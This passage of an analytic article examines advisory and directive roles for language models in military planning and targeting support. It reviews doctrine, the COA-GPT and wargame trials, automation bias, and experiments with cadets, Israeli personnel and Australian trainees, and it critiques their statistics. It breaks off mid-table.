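# Advisory and directive roles for language models in military decision support

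## How military staffs use decision aids, and what "advisory" and "directive" mean

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, generates options or recommends actions for a person who has the authority to decide. Armed forces have used such software for decades, and developers have more recently begun to build it around large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text and answer requests in ordinary prose. These models can summarise intelligence reports, draft and rank plans, and nominate targets, work that staff officers (who help a commander plan and run operations) used to do themselves. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists American projects including Thunderforge, a planning platform from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft that the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe have piloted. The older and better-known Maven Smart System,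 which combines data from many sources, mostly for targeting, had 20,000 active users by 2025. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report in *Beyond Targeting* (2026) that every US combatant command, the top tier of American operational headquarters, held licences for Maven by early 2026.

Formally, the software advises and a commander decides. How much the commander decides in practice is harder to determine, because it depends on whether the software presents three options or one recommendation, how confident its output sounds, and how much of the preparation it did before anyone reviewed it. Arguments about this become confused when people use "advisory" to mean both "somebody has to approve it" and "somebody actually judged it".

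### How a staff prepares a decision

The US Army calls its planning method the military decisionmaking process. The Center for Army Lessons Learned describes it in *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders. The Army has since moved the process into FM 5-0, a dedicated planning manual, according to its announcement *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*.

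The process starts when a unit receives a mission. The commander alerts the staff, works out how much time is available and gives initial guidance. In mission analysis, the staff studies the higher headquarters' order, the enemy, the terrain, the weather and the civilians in the area, identifies the critical facts, makes assumptions where facts are missing, and drafts a statement of the problem. It also sets the criteria for judging plans before it develops any. The staff then develops courses of action, each a complete candidate plan for accomplishing the mission. It wargames each one by playing it through move by move against the enemy's likely responses, then compares the results and recommends a plan. The commander chooses a plan, the staff writes it up as an operation order, and subordinate units carry it out.

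While the staff analyses the mission, the commander analyses it separately. The Center for Army Lessons Learned values this because it gives the commander a frame of reference for assessing the staff's work quickly. A commander who has already formed a view can notice when a recommendation is odd.

The process is also slow. Over the decade before the handbook appeared, trainers at the Army's combat training centres saw units lose much of their ability to plan in detail. Units short of time often skipped whole steps, which most of the trainers thought was a mistake. Errors made early cause more trouble as planning goes on. Software that completes a skipped step in seconds has an obvious appeal.

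Doctrine makes the commander responsible for the result. In the U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0* (2012), since replaced by later editions, the commander drives the process and the staff helps the commander understand situations and make and implement decisions. An article from NDU Press (2018), the publishing arm of the U.S. National Defense University, states that the commander alone is responsible for the decision and concludes that the commander must therefore be deeply involved in every step leading up to it.

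### Where a language model enters

A language model can enter at almost any of these steps. The best-described American example helps develop courses of action. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) present an assistant they built at the Army Research Laboratory on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. They put excerpts of doctrine on forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, into the model's instructions, along with the commands it could give to units in a simulator, and did not retrain it. The user supplies the objective, a description of the terrain and a list of friendly and enemy forces. Within seconds the program returns several courses of action, each with a name, a purpose and a sketch map. The user picks one and types corrections, and the program revises the plan. After approval, it runs the plan in the simulator, a militarised version of the computer game *StarCraft II*.

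A person therefore intervenes three times, to choose, to correct and to approve. In the published experiments, though, Goecks and Waytowich standardised the corrections to compare results fairly. Every plan in the human-feedback condition got the same two typed instructions, the first of which was that both friendly aviation units should engage the enemy's aviation unit. The experiments thus provide little evidence of how a commander would use the chance to object.

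Two years later the program was still an experiment. Soldiers tried it at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026 during Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army exercise. They could now also express their intent by drawing on a shared map. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), future work will examine how generative AI changes the traditional responsibilities of planning staffs.

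Later in the process, a language model can referee the wargame. Weist, Kepley and Musgrove, an instructor and two students at the Army's Command and General Staff College, describe a trial of this in *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). They gave a commercial-style model the relevant manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities, and had it judge the outcome of each turn for two courses of action.

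### What free text changes

Older decision aids mostly ran on rules. The air defence systems Patriot and Aegis, which the US military deployed in the 1980s, contained expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that Patriot and Aegis could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators switched that function on. A rigid older aid can therefore have more power over events than a fluent language model, though language models change what kind of thing a person has to check.

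In a rule-based aid, someone had to anticipate each condition and code it before deployment, such as an object crossing a perimeter or a battery running low. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, contrasts this with agents built on language models, which are connected to tools and a memory so that they can work through many steps unprompted. Halfway through an operation, a commander could tell such an agent in plain words that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and ask which one. The agent would then search cameras and reports, determining as it went what counts as evidence. Davidovic's cases are hypothetical, and she acknowledges that outsiders don't know how far armies have got with such agents, but her contrast does not depend on field data because it concerns how goals enter the software.

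An officer can trace an alert from a rule-based aid to the rule that triggered it, and the same input will normally trigger it again. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning scenario in which an agent gives two staffs different options for the same problem, though neither staff has made a mistake. In another scenario, a naval watch officer takes over a picture of the current situation that an agent has maintained across shifts. The picture includes both sensor observations and the agent's inferences, and the display does not distinguish them. Richard and colleagues derived these problems from the known properties of agents and from existing test methods, without running trials of their own.

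The wording of a request also affects the model's advice. In the staff college wargame, the first request listed every friendly action in detail, and the model's verdicts consistently favoured the friendly side. For the other course of action, two copies of the model ran in parallel, one given the detailed list and the other only the main effort and key tasks. The staff found the results from the shorter request far more realistic. A single wargame and the staff's own impression of realism are too little to conclude that short prompts are better, but the wargame does show that an officer can unintentionally tilt the advice just by describing the plan thoroughly.

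Free text also comes with reasons, which can help or mislead. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present errors confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. In the same wargame, the reasons helped. Three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies, and the model's output put the friendly force at 75% of its combat power and the enemy at 40%. The staff thought this was far too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, the reply cited the full effect of the available air support and artillery, whereas the staff had been assuming, without noticing, that this support would achieve little. When they reran the turn, friendly strength came out at 65% with weak artillery, 70% with weak close air support and 55% with both weak.

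The paper concludes that the model's logic was sound. That goes a little far, because rerunning the same model can test whether its results change sensibly with its inputs, but it cannot show that 75% was the right number. The staff did discover an assumption they had never written down, because they had a prior opinion to compare with the output.

### From advisory to directive

In an advisory role, the system provides information or suggestions, and nothing happens until a person makes a decision. In a directive role, the system gives instructions, and people carry them out unless they object. A quick way to tell the roles apart is to check whether action goes ahead when nobody responds.

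Advisory and directive are the two ends of a scale. A system may only show sorted reports, or it may also list options, rank them, or recommend one and wait for approval. Each step makes it less work for the person to agree and more work to respond in any other way. Software that acts by itself, as Patriot and Aegis could, lies beyond the directive end because no person has to carry out the action.

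A single position on this scale rarely describes a whole system. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They divided the work into four stages that are still the usual ones: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They also insisted that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. The table applies the four stages to an invented case, a column of vehicles approaching a bridge.

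| Stage | Advisory role | Directive role |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The system lists sensors that could look at the road, and an officer picks one | The system assigns a drone crew to the road, and the crew flies there unless it objects |
| Analysing it | The system flags the column as possibly hostile and shows the reports behind the flag | The system marks the column as hostile on the shared map, and units treat it so unless somebody contests the label |
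| Selecting an action | The system sets out three ways to hold the bridge | The system names the unit that is to block the road, and the staff writes the order unless it objects |
| Carrying it out | The system drafts timings for the move, which wait for a signature | The system sends units their timings and corrections, and they comply unless they object |

The same product can be in the left column for selecting an action and in the right column for acquiring information. Its makers could honestly describe it as advisory because a commander approves every action. But an agent that selects which sources to consult also determines what the commander knows when approving an action. Richard and colleagues count this as a transfer of decision rights and observe that it often happens without the organisation explicitly deciding to make it.

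### Formal authority and practical influence

An organisation can learn who has formal authority, meaning who must approve a decision, from its own regulations. To find out who has practical influence, meaning whose judgment determines the outcome, it would have to change the recommendation, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changed.

The two can differ without anybody breaking a rule. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an imagined strike. Intelligence analysts ask a system to find and prioritise targets. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and posts by nearby civilians into a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, then learns that the target is about to move and asks for new options using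 only the forces already in place. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius and includes a new estimate of harm. The analyst, the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against letting the target escape.

People approve everything important in this story, and the system flags the larger blast. But all three people have only minutes to weigh numbers the system produced about a target it ranked. They may never have considered a site it ranked fortieth. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the system has already shaped the decision by the time a human formally authorises it.

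Staff officers have always filtered the options that reach a commander. A commander choosing among three courses of action does not see a fourth that a major has already rejected, but this does not put the major in command. Not every influence on a commander is therefore a loss of control. However, the commander knows the major, can ask what was rejected and why, and has probably learned over some months when to discount the major's enthusiasm. A commander has none of this experience with a new language model at first, and an update may undo whatever the staff has learned about it.

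Davidovic goes much further, arguing that agents take over initiative and interpretation, so that human judgment becomes ineffectual in the parts of the kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) where agents operate. If an agent has decided what to look for and what the findings mean, an approving officer has little left to judge. She bases this argument on how agents work and offers no measurements of what officers do with their output. She identifies where influence could pass to the software, but how much does pass depends on how people respond to advice.

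### Relying too much and too little

In a 1997 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They called neglect of a useful aid "disuse". The review predates language models and covered other kinds of aids, but its categories also apply to language models.

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. It produces commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the aid gave no alert. An officer who sends a unit to a crossing that the aid wrongly listed as intact makes a commission error. Language models make omission errors harder to guard against. When a rule-based alarm does not sound, the officer can tell that no rule fired, but when a two-page summary of ninety reports does not mention a minefield,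 the officer cannot tell whether no report mentioned it or the summary left it out.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice when it would have improved the decision. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The rate at which officers accept a machine's recommendations is therefore, by itself, almost no evidence of whether they rely on it appropriately. A 95% acceptance rate may be excellent if the rejected 5% were the wrong recommendations, or disastrous if officers rejected sound advice and followed wrong advice.

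### How accurate a person and an aid can be together

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a person and a decision aid each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is hostile. The aid is right with probability *p*, the person alone is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. There are four cases, depending on whether each is right or wrong.

| Aid | Person alone | Probability | If *p* = 0.90 and *h* = 0.75 |
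|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | *ph* | 0.675 |
| Right | Wrong | *p*(1 − *h*) | 0.225 |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − *p*)*h* | 0.075 |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*) | 0.025 |

When the two agree, the person keeps the shared answer. When they disagree, the person switches to the aid's answer with probability *s*, whichever of them is right. The team is then correct whenever both are right, in a share *s* of the cases where only the aid is right, and in a share 1 − *s* of the cases where only the person is:

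*ph* + *s* · *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *s*) · (1 − *p*)*h* = *h* + *s*(*p* − *h*)

The result is a weighted average of *h* and *p*, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. With the figures in the table, a person who never switches scores 0.75, one who switches half the time scores 0.825, and one who always switches scores 0.90. When the aid is better than the person, indiscriminate reliance therefore gives the best result if the person always switches (*s* = 1). The officer then keeps full formal authority over every decision but has no practical influence on any of them.

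To be more accurate than the aid, the officer has to tell its good advice from its bad. Suppose the officer switches to the aid's answer in 80% of the disagreements where the aid is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. Accuracy is then 0.675 + 0.80 × 0.225 + 0.70 × 0.075 = 0.9075, slightly above that of the aid alone. This officer switches in 67.5% of all disagreements. An officer who switched equally often but at random would have an accuracy of about 0.851, so telling good advice from bad adds more than five percentage points.

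The team's margin over the aid alone is small, and mild algorithm aversion would eliminate it. If the officer accepted good corrections 70% of the time instead of 80%, accuracy would fall to 0.885 and the headquarters would do better to always follow the aid. Even an officer who never accepted wrong advice would have to accept more than two thirds of the good corrections to be more accurate than the aid. If the officer could always tell right advice from wrong, the team's accuracy would reach 0.975, and it would err only when the officer and the aid were both wrong.

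In real planning, courses of action are seldom simply right or wrong. Striking a civilian truck is also a far worse error than losing track of a hostile one, so equal accuracy can hide very unequal harm. Assuming independence is optimistic too. The formula for indiscriminate switching holds without it, because the gap between "only the aid is right" and "only the person is right" always equals *p* − *h*. But the team can beat the aid only in the cases in the third row of the table, where the aid is wrong and the person would have been right, and there are fewer of these when both work from the same faulty report. If the person alone would have repeated every one of the aid's errors, there are none, and the team cannot exceed 0.90 however carefully the person reviews the recommendations. A commander who analyses the mission separately before seeing the recommendation is less likely to repeat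 the aid's errors.

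## Experiments on how military personnel respond to machine advice

Researchers can test whether people can tell good advice from bad by asking them a question, showing them advice and letting them revise their answers. If the researchers control when the advice is wrong, they can count how often people give up a right answer for a wrong one and how often people keep a wrong answer despite correct advice. Few have done this with soldiers. Of the five studies closest to military work, two use this design, one with civilians and one with American cadets. In the other three, Israeli personnel approved or refused strikes, Australian cadets decided whether to shoot, and senior American officers rated their trust in a hypothetical technology.

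None of the aids was a language model. The civilians and the American cadets read a sentence that identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile. The Israelis used a copy of a targeting system, the Australians saw labels on a video, and the senior officers read a list of features. The results may not fully apply to language models, because people may treat a conversational assistant differently from these simpler aids, and none of the five studies tested whether they do.

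### Changing an answer after advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look. In the five easier rounds something partly obscured the aircraft, and in the five harder ones one of its features was completely hidden. After each answer a supposed team member made a recommendation, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

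The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described it as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training, and its recommendation was right or wrong at random. These three variables made eight combinations. In a ninth condition, the control, participants received no recommendation and their first answer was final.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the aid as extensively tested and trained raised the rate by less than two percentage points, whether the aid was an algorithm or an analyst. Familiarity with AI mattered more. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's experience with, exposure to and knowledge of AI into an index. Their model predicts that after advice from the algorithm, people at the bottom of the index change their answers 20% of the time. The rate climbs to 25% as the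 index rises, then drops to 16% at the top.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On this account, people with no background in AI distrust it, those with some background trust it too much, and those with a lot of background know when to check it.

The data support a weaker conclusion, because the curve shows which people change their minds but not which of them rely on the aid appropriately. A changed answer is not in itself a sign of bias. The advice was right about as often as it was wrong, and the 20%, 25% and 16% include switches to both right and wrong answers. Participants also had little to lose by switching, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. If the aid is right half the time and a person is right 53% of the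 time, the formula for indiscriminate switching puts someone who always switches only three percentage points below someone who never does. The top of the curve also rests on few people, as three quarters of the index scores were below about 0.31 and the highest was 0.86.

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of civilians by arguing that the people who do this kind of identification in the armed forces would have no reason to do it differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) then tested that claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course invited 529 cadets to take part, for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the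 earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds with advice, while comparable civilians did so in 23%. They also report the rates for each kind of adviser.

| Adviser | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested and trained | 8.5% | 11.7% |
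| Still in testing and training | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The only statistically significant difference within either group is between the cadets' 8.5% and 4.6%. The cadets responded to whether the adviser had completed its testing but hardly at all to whether it was a machine, while the civilians responded to neither.

These figures seem inconsistent. If the cadets changed 14% of their answers overall, the rates for algorithm and analyst should average about 14%, but they average less than half that. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the gap. The rates for algorithm and analyst roughly add up to the overall rate, 12.6% against 14% for the cadets and 23.2% against 23% for the civilians. That would happen if the changes after each kind of advice were divided by all the rounds with advice, instead of by the rounds with that kind of advice. The true rates would then be about twice as high, near 17%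 for the tested adviser and 9% for the untested one. The comparison between them would still hold, because both descriptions appeared equally often.

Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' sensitivity to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is a sensible habit, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the one still in training. The cadets could not have discovered this, because feedback stopped after the practice rounds. They took the claim about testing at face value, which will serve an officer well when such a claim is true and relevant, but badly when the developer tested the aid in a setting unlike the one where the officer is using it.

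### How often the cadets followed wrong advice

The best-known numbers from the West Point study are its error rates for automation bias and algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues counted automation bias as a commission error, in which a participant switched to the algorithm's wrong answer. They counted algorithm aversion when a participant failed to follow the algorithm's correct advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. The rate of automation bias was 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians, and the rate of algorithm aversion was 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians.

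The denominators make the face-value reading of these figures very doubtful. On that reading, cadets seldom accepted bad advice but rejected good advice almost half the time, as civilians did.

The percentages are shares of 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. According to the text, the researchers looked for rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But the totals seem to include all the easier rounds with the algorithm's advice, even those in which it agreed with that answer. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and got the algorithm's advice in about 44% of them, or about 519 rounds. The same calculation for the civilians gives 702 × 5 × 0.45, or about 1,580. If the researchers had kept only the contradictions, the totals should be about half as large.

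The advice was correct in about half of the rounds. The paper counts aversion in 229 of the cadets' roughly 258 such rounds (89%) and in 718 of the civilians' roughly 796 (90%). It is much more likely that most of these participants had the right answer from the start than that they rejected nine in ten good corrections. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer, but it probably also counts people who agreed with the algorithm, and the appendix does not separate them. The similar aversion rates for cadets and civilians (44.4% and 45.1% of all rounds) are therefore poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that military training does not affect algorithm aversion.

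The figures for automation bias, by contrast, are too low, because half of the rounds in the denominator had correct advice and so gave no chance to follow wrong advice. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by their roughly 258 rounds with wrong advice gives 7.8%, and dividing the civilians' 143 by 796 gives 18.0%. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a regression, a statistical model, to only the rounds with wrong advice. It gives similar rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%), and these are the better figures to quote. The main finding holds, since the cadets' error rate is less than half the civilians' by either method. However, cadets followed wrong advice in about one in twelve of the rounds where they received it, not the one in twenty-five that the original figure implies.

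The cadets were right in 77% of their practice rounds. To estimate roughly how well they told good advice from bad, we also have to assume that they did equally well in the easier rounds and that nobody changed an answer the algorithm had agreed with.

| Advice to cadets | Rounds | Rounds in which it contradicted them | Times they switched | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 258 | 59 | 29 | 49% |
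| Wrong | 258 | 199 | 20 | 10% |

On these assumptions, the cadets accepted half of the corrections they needed and a tenth of those that would have misled them. This suggests a real, though far from perfect, ability to tell good corrections from bad ones, which the headline figures conceal. The same arithmetic implies that the civilians, who were right in only 52% of their practice rounds, accepted 20% of the good corrections and 35% of the bad ones, which is implausible. The civilians probably did better in the easier rounds than in practice, so the assumption that accuracy was the same in both may be wrong for the cadets as well. Settling this would require a breakdown of the results by first answer.

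The study can't establish whether training is why the cadets made fewer errors, because it had no group of untrained cadets. Defense One nonetheless credited training in its headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), and the cadets do study human-machine teaming. But they also differed from the civilians in other ways. West Point had selected them, and the civilians had taken the survey in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025 the cadets had had more than two years to watch chatbots make mistakes. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while among the civilians agreement led by 27 points.

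The difference between cadets and civilians remains after the regression adjusts for age, sex, accuracy in practice, attitudes to AI and background in AI. But background in AI did not predict who made errors, which fits poorly with the theory that knowing about AI protected the cadets, and with the curve in the nine-country survey. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest such training could work, but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military average at present.

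### Approving strikes that a machine recommends

The largest study of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers recreated the interface and functions of a decision-support system now used for targeting and had participants decide on strikes, a harder decision than identifying an aircraft, which has a right answer.

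Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa, one of the three researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. A reader of the paper, commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the abstract, describes this information as three points of source data for each strike. The same reader says that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

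Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting. Legal scholars often assume that officers will approve whatever a targeting system proposes, and he is right that they have mostly lacked data to support this. His result is evidence against a simple version of their claim, that officers give a recommendation more weight just because it comes from a machine.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the broader worry about rubber-stamping. The strike proposals had no known correct answers, so the researchers could compare how participants treated the two sources but could not measure how often participants were right. Participants may have undervalued the system or deferred too much to fellow officers. If they approved too many strikes from both sources, the comparison would not reveal it. The gap may have disappeared because source data led participants to approve more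 of the system's strikes or because it led them to approve fewer of the officers' strikes. According to the abstract, explanatory features promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the system's recommendations. But the comparison shows only that the source stopped mattering once participants could see what a recommendation was based on, not that their decisions improved. Shereshevsky himself calls it a single study with clear limitations.

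Senior American officers also gave great weight to civilian harm. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, ran what survey researchers call a conjoint experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where experienced officers prepare for senior posts. In a conjoint experiment people rate whole packages of features that vary at random, which allows the researcher to estimate how much each feature matters. Lushenko's officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an adversary of similar strength. They rated their trust in nine versions of it, which differed in nine respects:

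- the platform (ground, air or space) and the purpose
- precision and degree of autonomy
- civilian deaths, soldiers saved and contribution to the mission
- regulation, and which other countries had adopted it

On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust fell to 0.47 for technologies that caused the most civilian deaths, the largest effect in the study. It was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted technologies that shared control with a person (0.68) more than fully autonomous ones (0.59) or manually operated ones. They were especially wary of fully autonomous systems that carried out strikes. International regulation raised trust. Neither the platform nor which other countries had adopted the technology made a clear difference.

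These officers wanted a machine that was accurate, spared civilians and left a person partly in charge, which is useful to know but unsurprising. Lushenko treats the results as evidence about strategic-level decisions, the "war room" of the title, but the officers were rating equipment used in the field. They also knew things about it that no officer knows in advance, such as how many civilians it would kill. None of them received or acted on advice from a machine, so a rating of 0.70 for a precise system does not predict whether an officer would notice when that system was wrong. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the strain of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep.

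### Labels that changed nothing

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues came closer to watching people use an aid while events unfolded. Each of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds on a computer, playing the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each clip a stranger appeared, and the trainee could click the mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. The trainees' orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

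In one series of clips, the stranger came out of a cabin in civilian or military clothing, carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Each clip had correct labels, incorrect labels or no labels. The labels were like those produced by vision AI, software that draws a box around an object and names it.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that some trainees may have ignored the labels because they had been told at the start that the labels might be wrong. The researchers also suggest that people may prefer to rely on their own eyes rather than a machine's report, especially when the decision is serious.

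If the trainees did rely on their own eyes, they often judged wrongly in the cabin scenes. Assuming the estimates are log-odds, as is usual for models of this kind, those for the sharper footage imply that participants decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger carried a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but the study detected no benefit from them.

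The experiment might have missed an effect, though. The 81 trainees made 972 decisions, which the researchers split across four analyses. For the sharper footage of people walking past, the estimated effect of a correct label was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with anything from slightly worse decisions to much better ones. In a longer paper on the same experiment, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical disquiet about vision AI is premature. A null result from 81 people who had been warned about the labels is weak evidence for that conclusion. It does show that an army cannot assume its soldiers will use an aid just because it is on the screen.

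### Why the results differ

The military participants did not defer completely to the machine in any of these studies, but the results otherwise differ. West Point cadets treated an algorithm and an analyst almost identically, Israeli personnel preferred the human, and the Australian trainees seem to have ignored the aid. Differences in study design could explain much of this variation.

| Study | When the advice came | Could participants check it? | What the researchers measured |
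|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | After the participant had answered | Yes in the easier rounds, not fully in the harder ones | Changed answers and, in the second study, errors |
| *Black Box Warfare* | With the proposed strike | Partly, when source data came with it | Approval of strikes |
| Dobos and colleagues | While the participant was watching | Yes, by looking at the video | Correct decisions to shoot or not |
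| Lushenko | No advice | No | Stated trust |

The West Point cadets probably made fewer errors because they had to answer before they saw any advice, and the survey then reminded them of their answers. A commander who analyses the mission separately from the staff is in a similar position. The 8.3% rate therefore applies to people who have just worked out their own answer, and armies should not expect it from an officer who opens a planning tool and finds a recommendation already there.

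The stakes may explain why the cadets and the Israelis responded differently. An aircraft is friendly or hostile whoever identifies it, so the source matters little. Approving a strike that will kill civilians involves responsibility as well as accuracy, and a participant may feel that an intelligence officer shares the responsibility in a way that software cannot. The greater reluctance at high collateral damage fits this explanation. So does Lushenko's finding that civilian deaths reduced trust more than anything else, although that study had no human source for comparison. The disappearance of the gap among the Israelis fits less well, because a few pieces of source data should not have removed it if responsibility were the whole explanation.

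When people can inspect the evidence, it may matter more to them than who or what interpreted it. The Israelis stopped distinguishing between officer and system when they could see source data. The Australians could watch the scene for themselves and apparently disregarded the labels. The aircraft surveys support this idea only weakly. Civilians in the nine-country survey changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, where they could not fully check the advice, but the difference was only about four percentage points.

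If the idea is right, these experiments understate how much staff officers will rely on an aid that reads reports for them. A participant can compare a wing tip with a reference picture in ten seconds, but a staff officer would have to read ninety intelligence reports to check a summary of them.

### What surveys miss about combat

The most serious omission from these experiments is prolonged use of an aid that is usually right. In the aircraft surveys, the advice was no better than chance, and participants had not used the adviser before. Real aids stay in service because they mostly work, and people stop checking them for the same reason. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A cadet who resists bad advice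 on ten aircraft in a 12-minute survey may be less alert after three months with an aid that has made only two mistakes.

Surveys also leave out the organisation around the person. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the automated tracking and identification of Patriot air defence systems contributed to three deaths. A system error began each accident, and the established practice of favouring automated settings contributed to it. The opposite failure occurred in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Procedures, workload and fear shaped both outcomes, and a questionnaire about one's own attitudes measures none of them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge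 that individual good judgment may not help much if soldiers are under standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

Participants also know that researchers are studying their decisions and that nobody will die. The first could make them check more carefully than they would in a headquarters at night, and the second could make them check less carefully. *Black Box Warfare* mentions reports that operators in Gaza approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. Neither the experiment nor those reports can refute the other, since the experiment's participants were not working through a long queue of targets in a war.

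The researchers could not measure omission errors in the aircraft surveys because participants could revise an answer only after a recommendation. The samples also leave gaps, since cadets have not yet commanded anyone in combat and the war-college officers, who had decades of service, were never given advice to respond to. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, mid-career officers and other branches of the armed forces.

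The survey showed cadets a sentence saying that an AI algorithm had identified the aircraft as friendly or hostile, followed by a sentence about the algorithm's testing and training. Defense One reported that cadets were less than half as likely as the public to trust "a mistaken chatbot", but the survey did not involve a chatbot. It also reported that cadets judged AI output by the tool's own confidence indicators. The indicator was the second sentence, which the researchers had written. It described the algorithm in general and did not give the probability that the identification shown to the cadet was correct.

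A conversation lets people do more than accept or refuse advice. A cadet who doubted the algorithm could only keep or change the first answer, whereas a staff officer who doubts a language model can ask for its reasons. The model's fluent reply may correct the error or give the officer a better argument for it. The replica in the Israeli study came closest to this because it could show source data, but those data were fixed in advance and did not change when a participant objected.

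## Presenting information, options or a single recommendation

In the test by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets saw advice in only one form, a sentence that named the answer. A language model can present the same material in almost any form, from a list of facts to an order. The choice of form, called recommendation framing, affects how much of the work behind the advice a reader must redo to find a mistake in it.

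### One situation, five versions

Suppose a battalion is defending a river with a bridge and, a few kilometres south, a ford. Twelve enemy vehicles are 40 minutes away. The battalion's reserve company can reach either crossing in 25 minutes but cannot hold both. On Monday, engineers reported that the ford was too deep for vehicles. By Thursday the river has fallen, and a patrol has seen enemy scouts measuring the depth at the ford. A language model receives both reports, but every version of its output in the table mistakenly relies on the engineers' report and omits the patrol's.

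| Form | What the model writes | What the reader must do to find the mistake |
|---|---|---|
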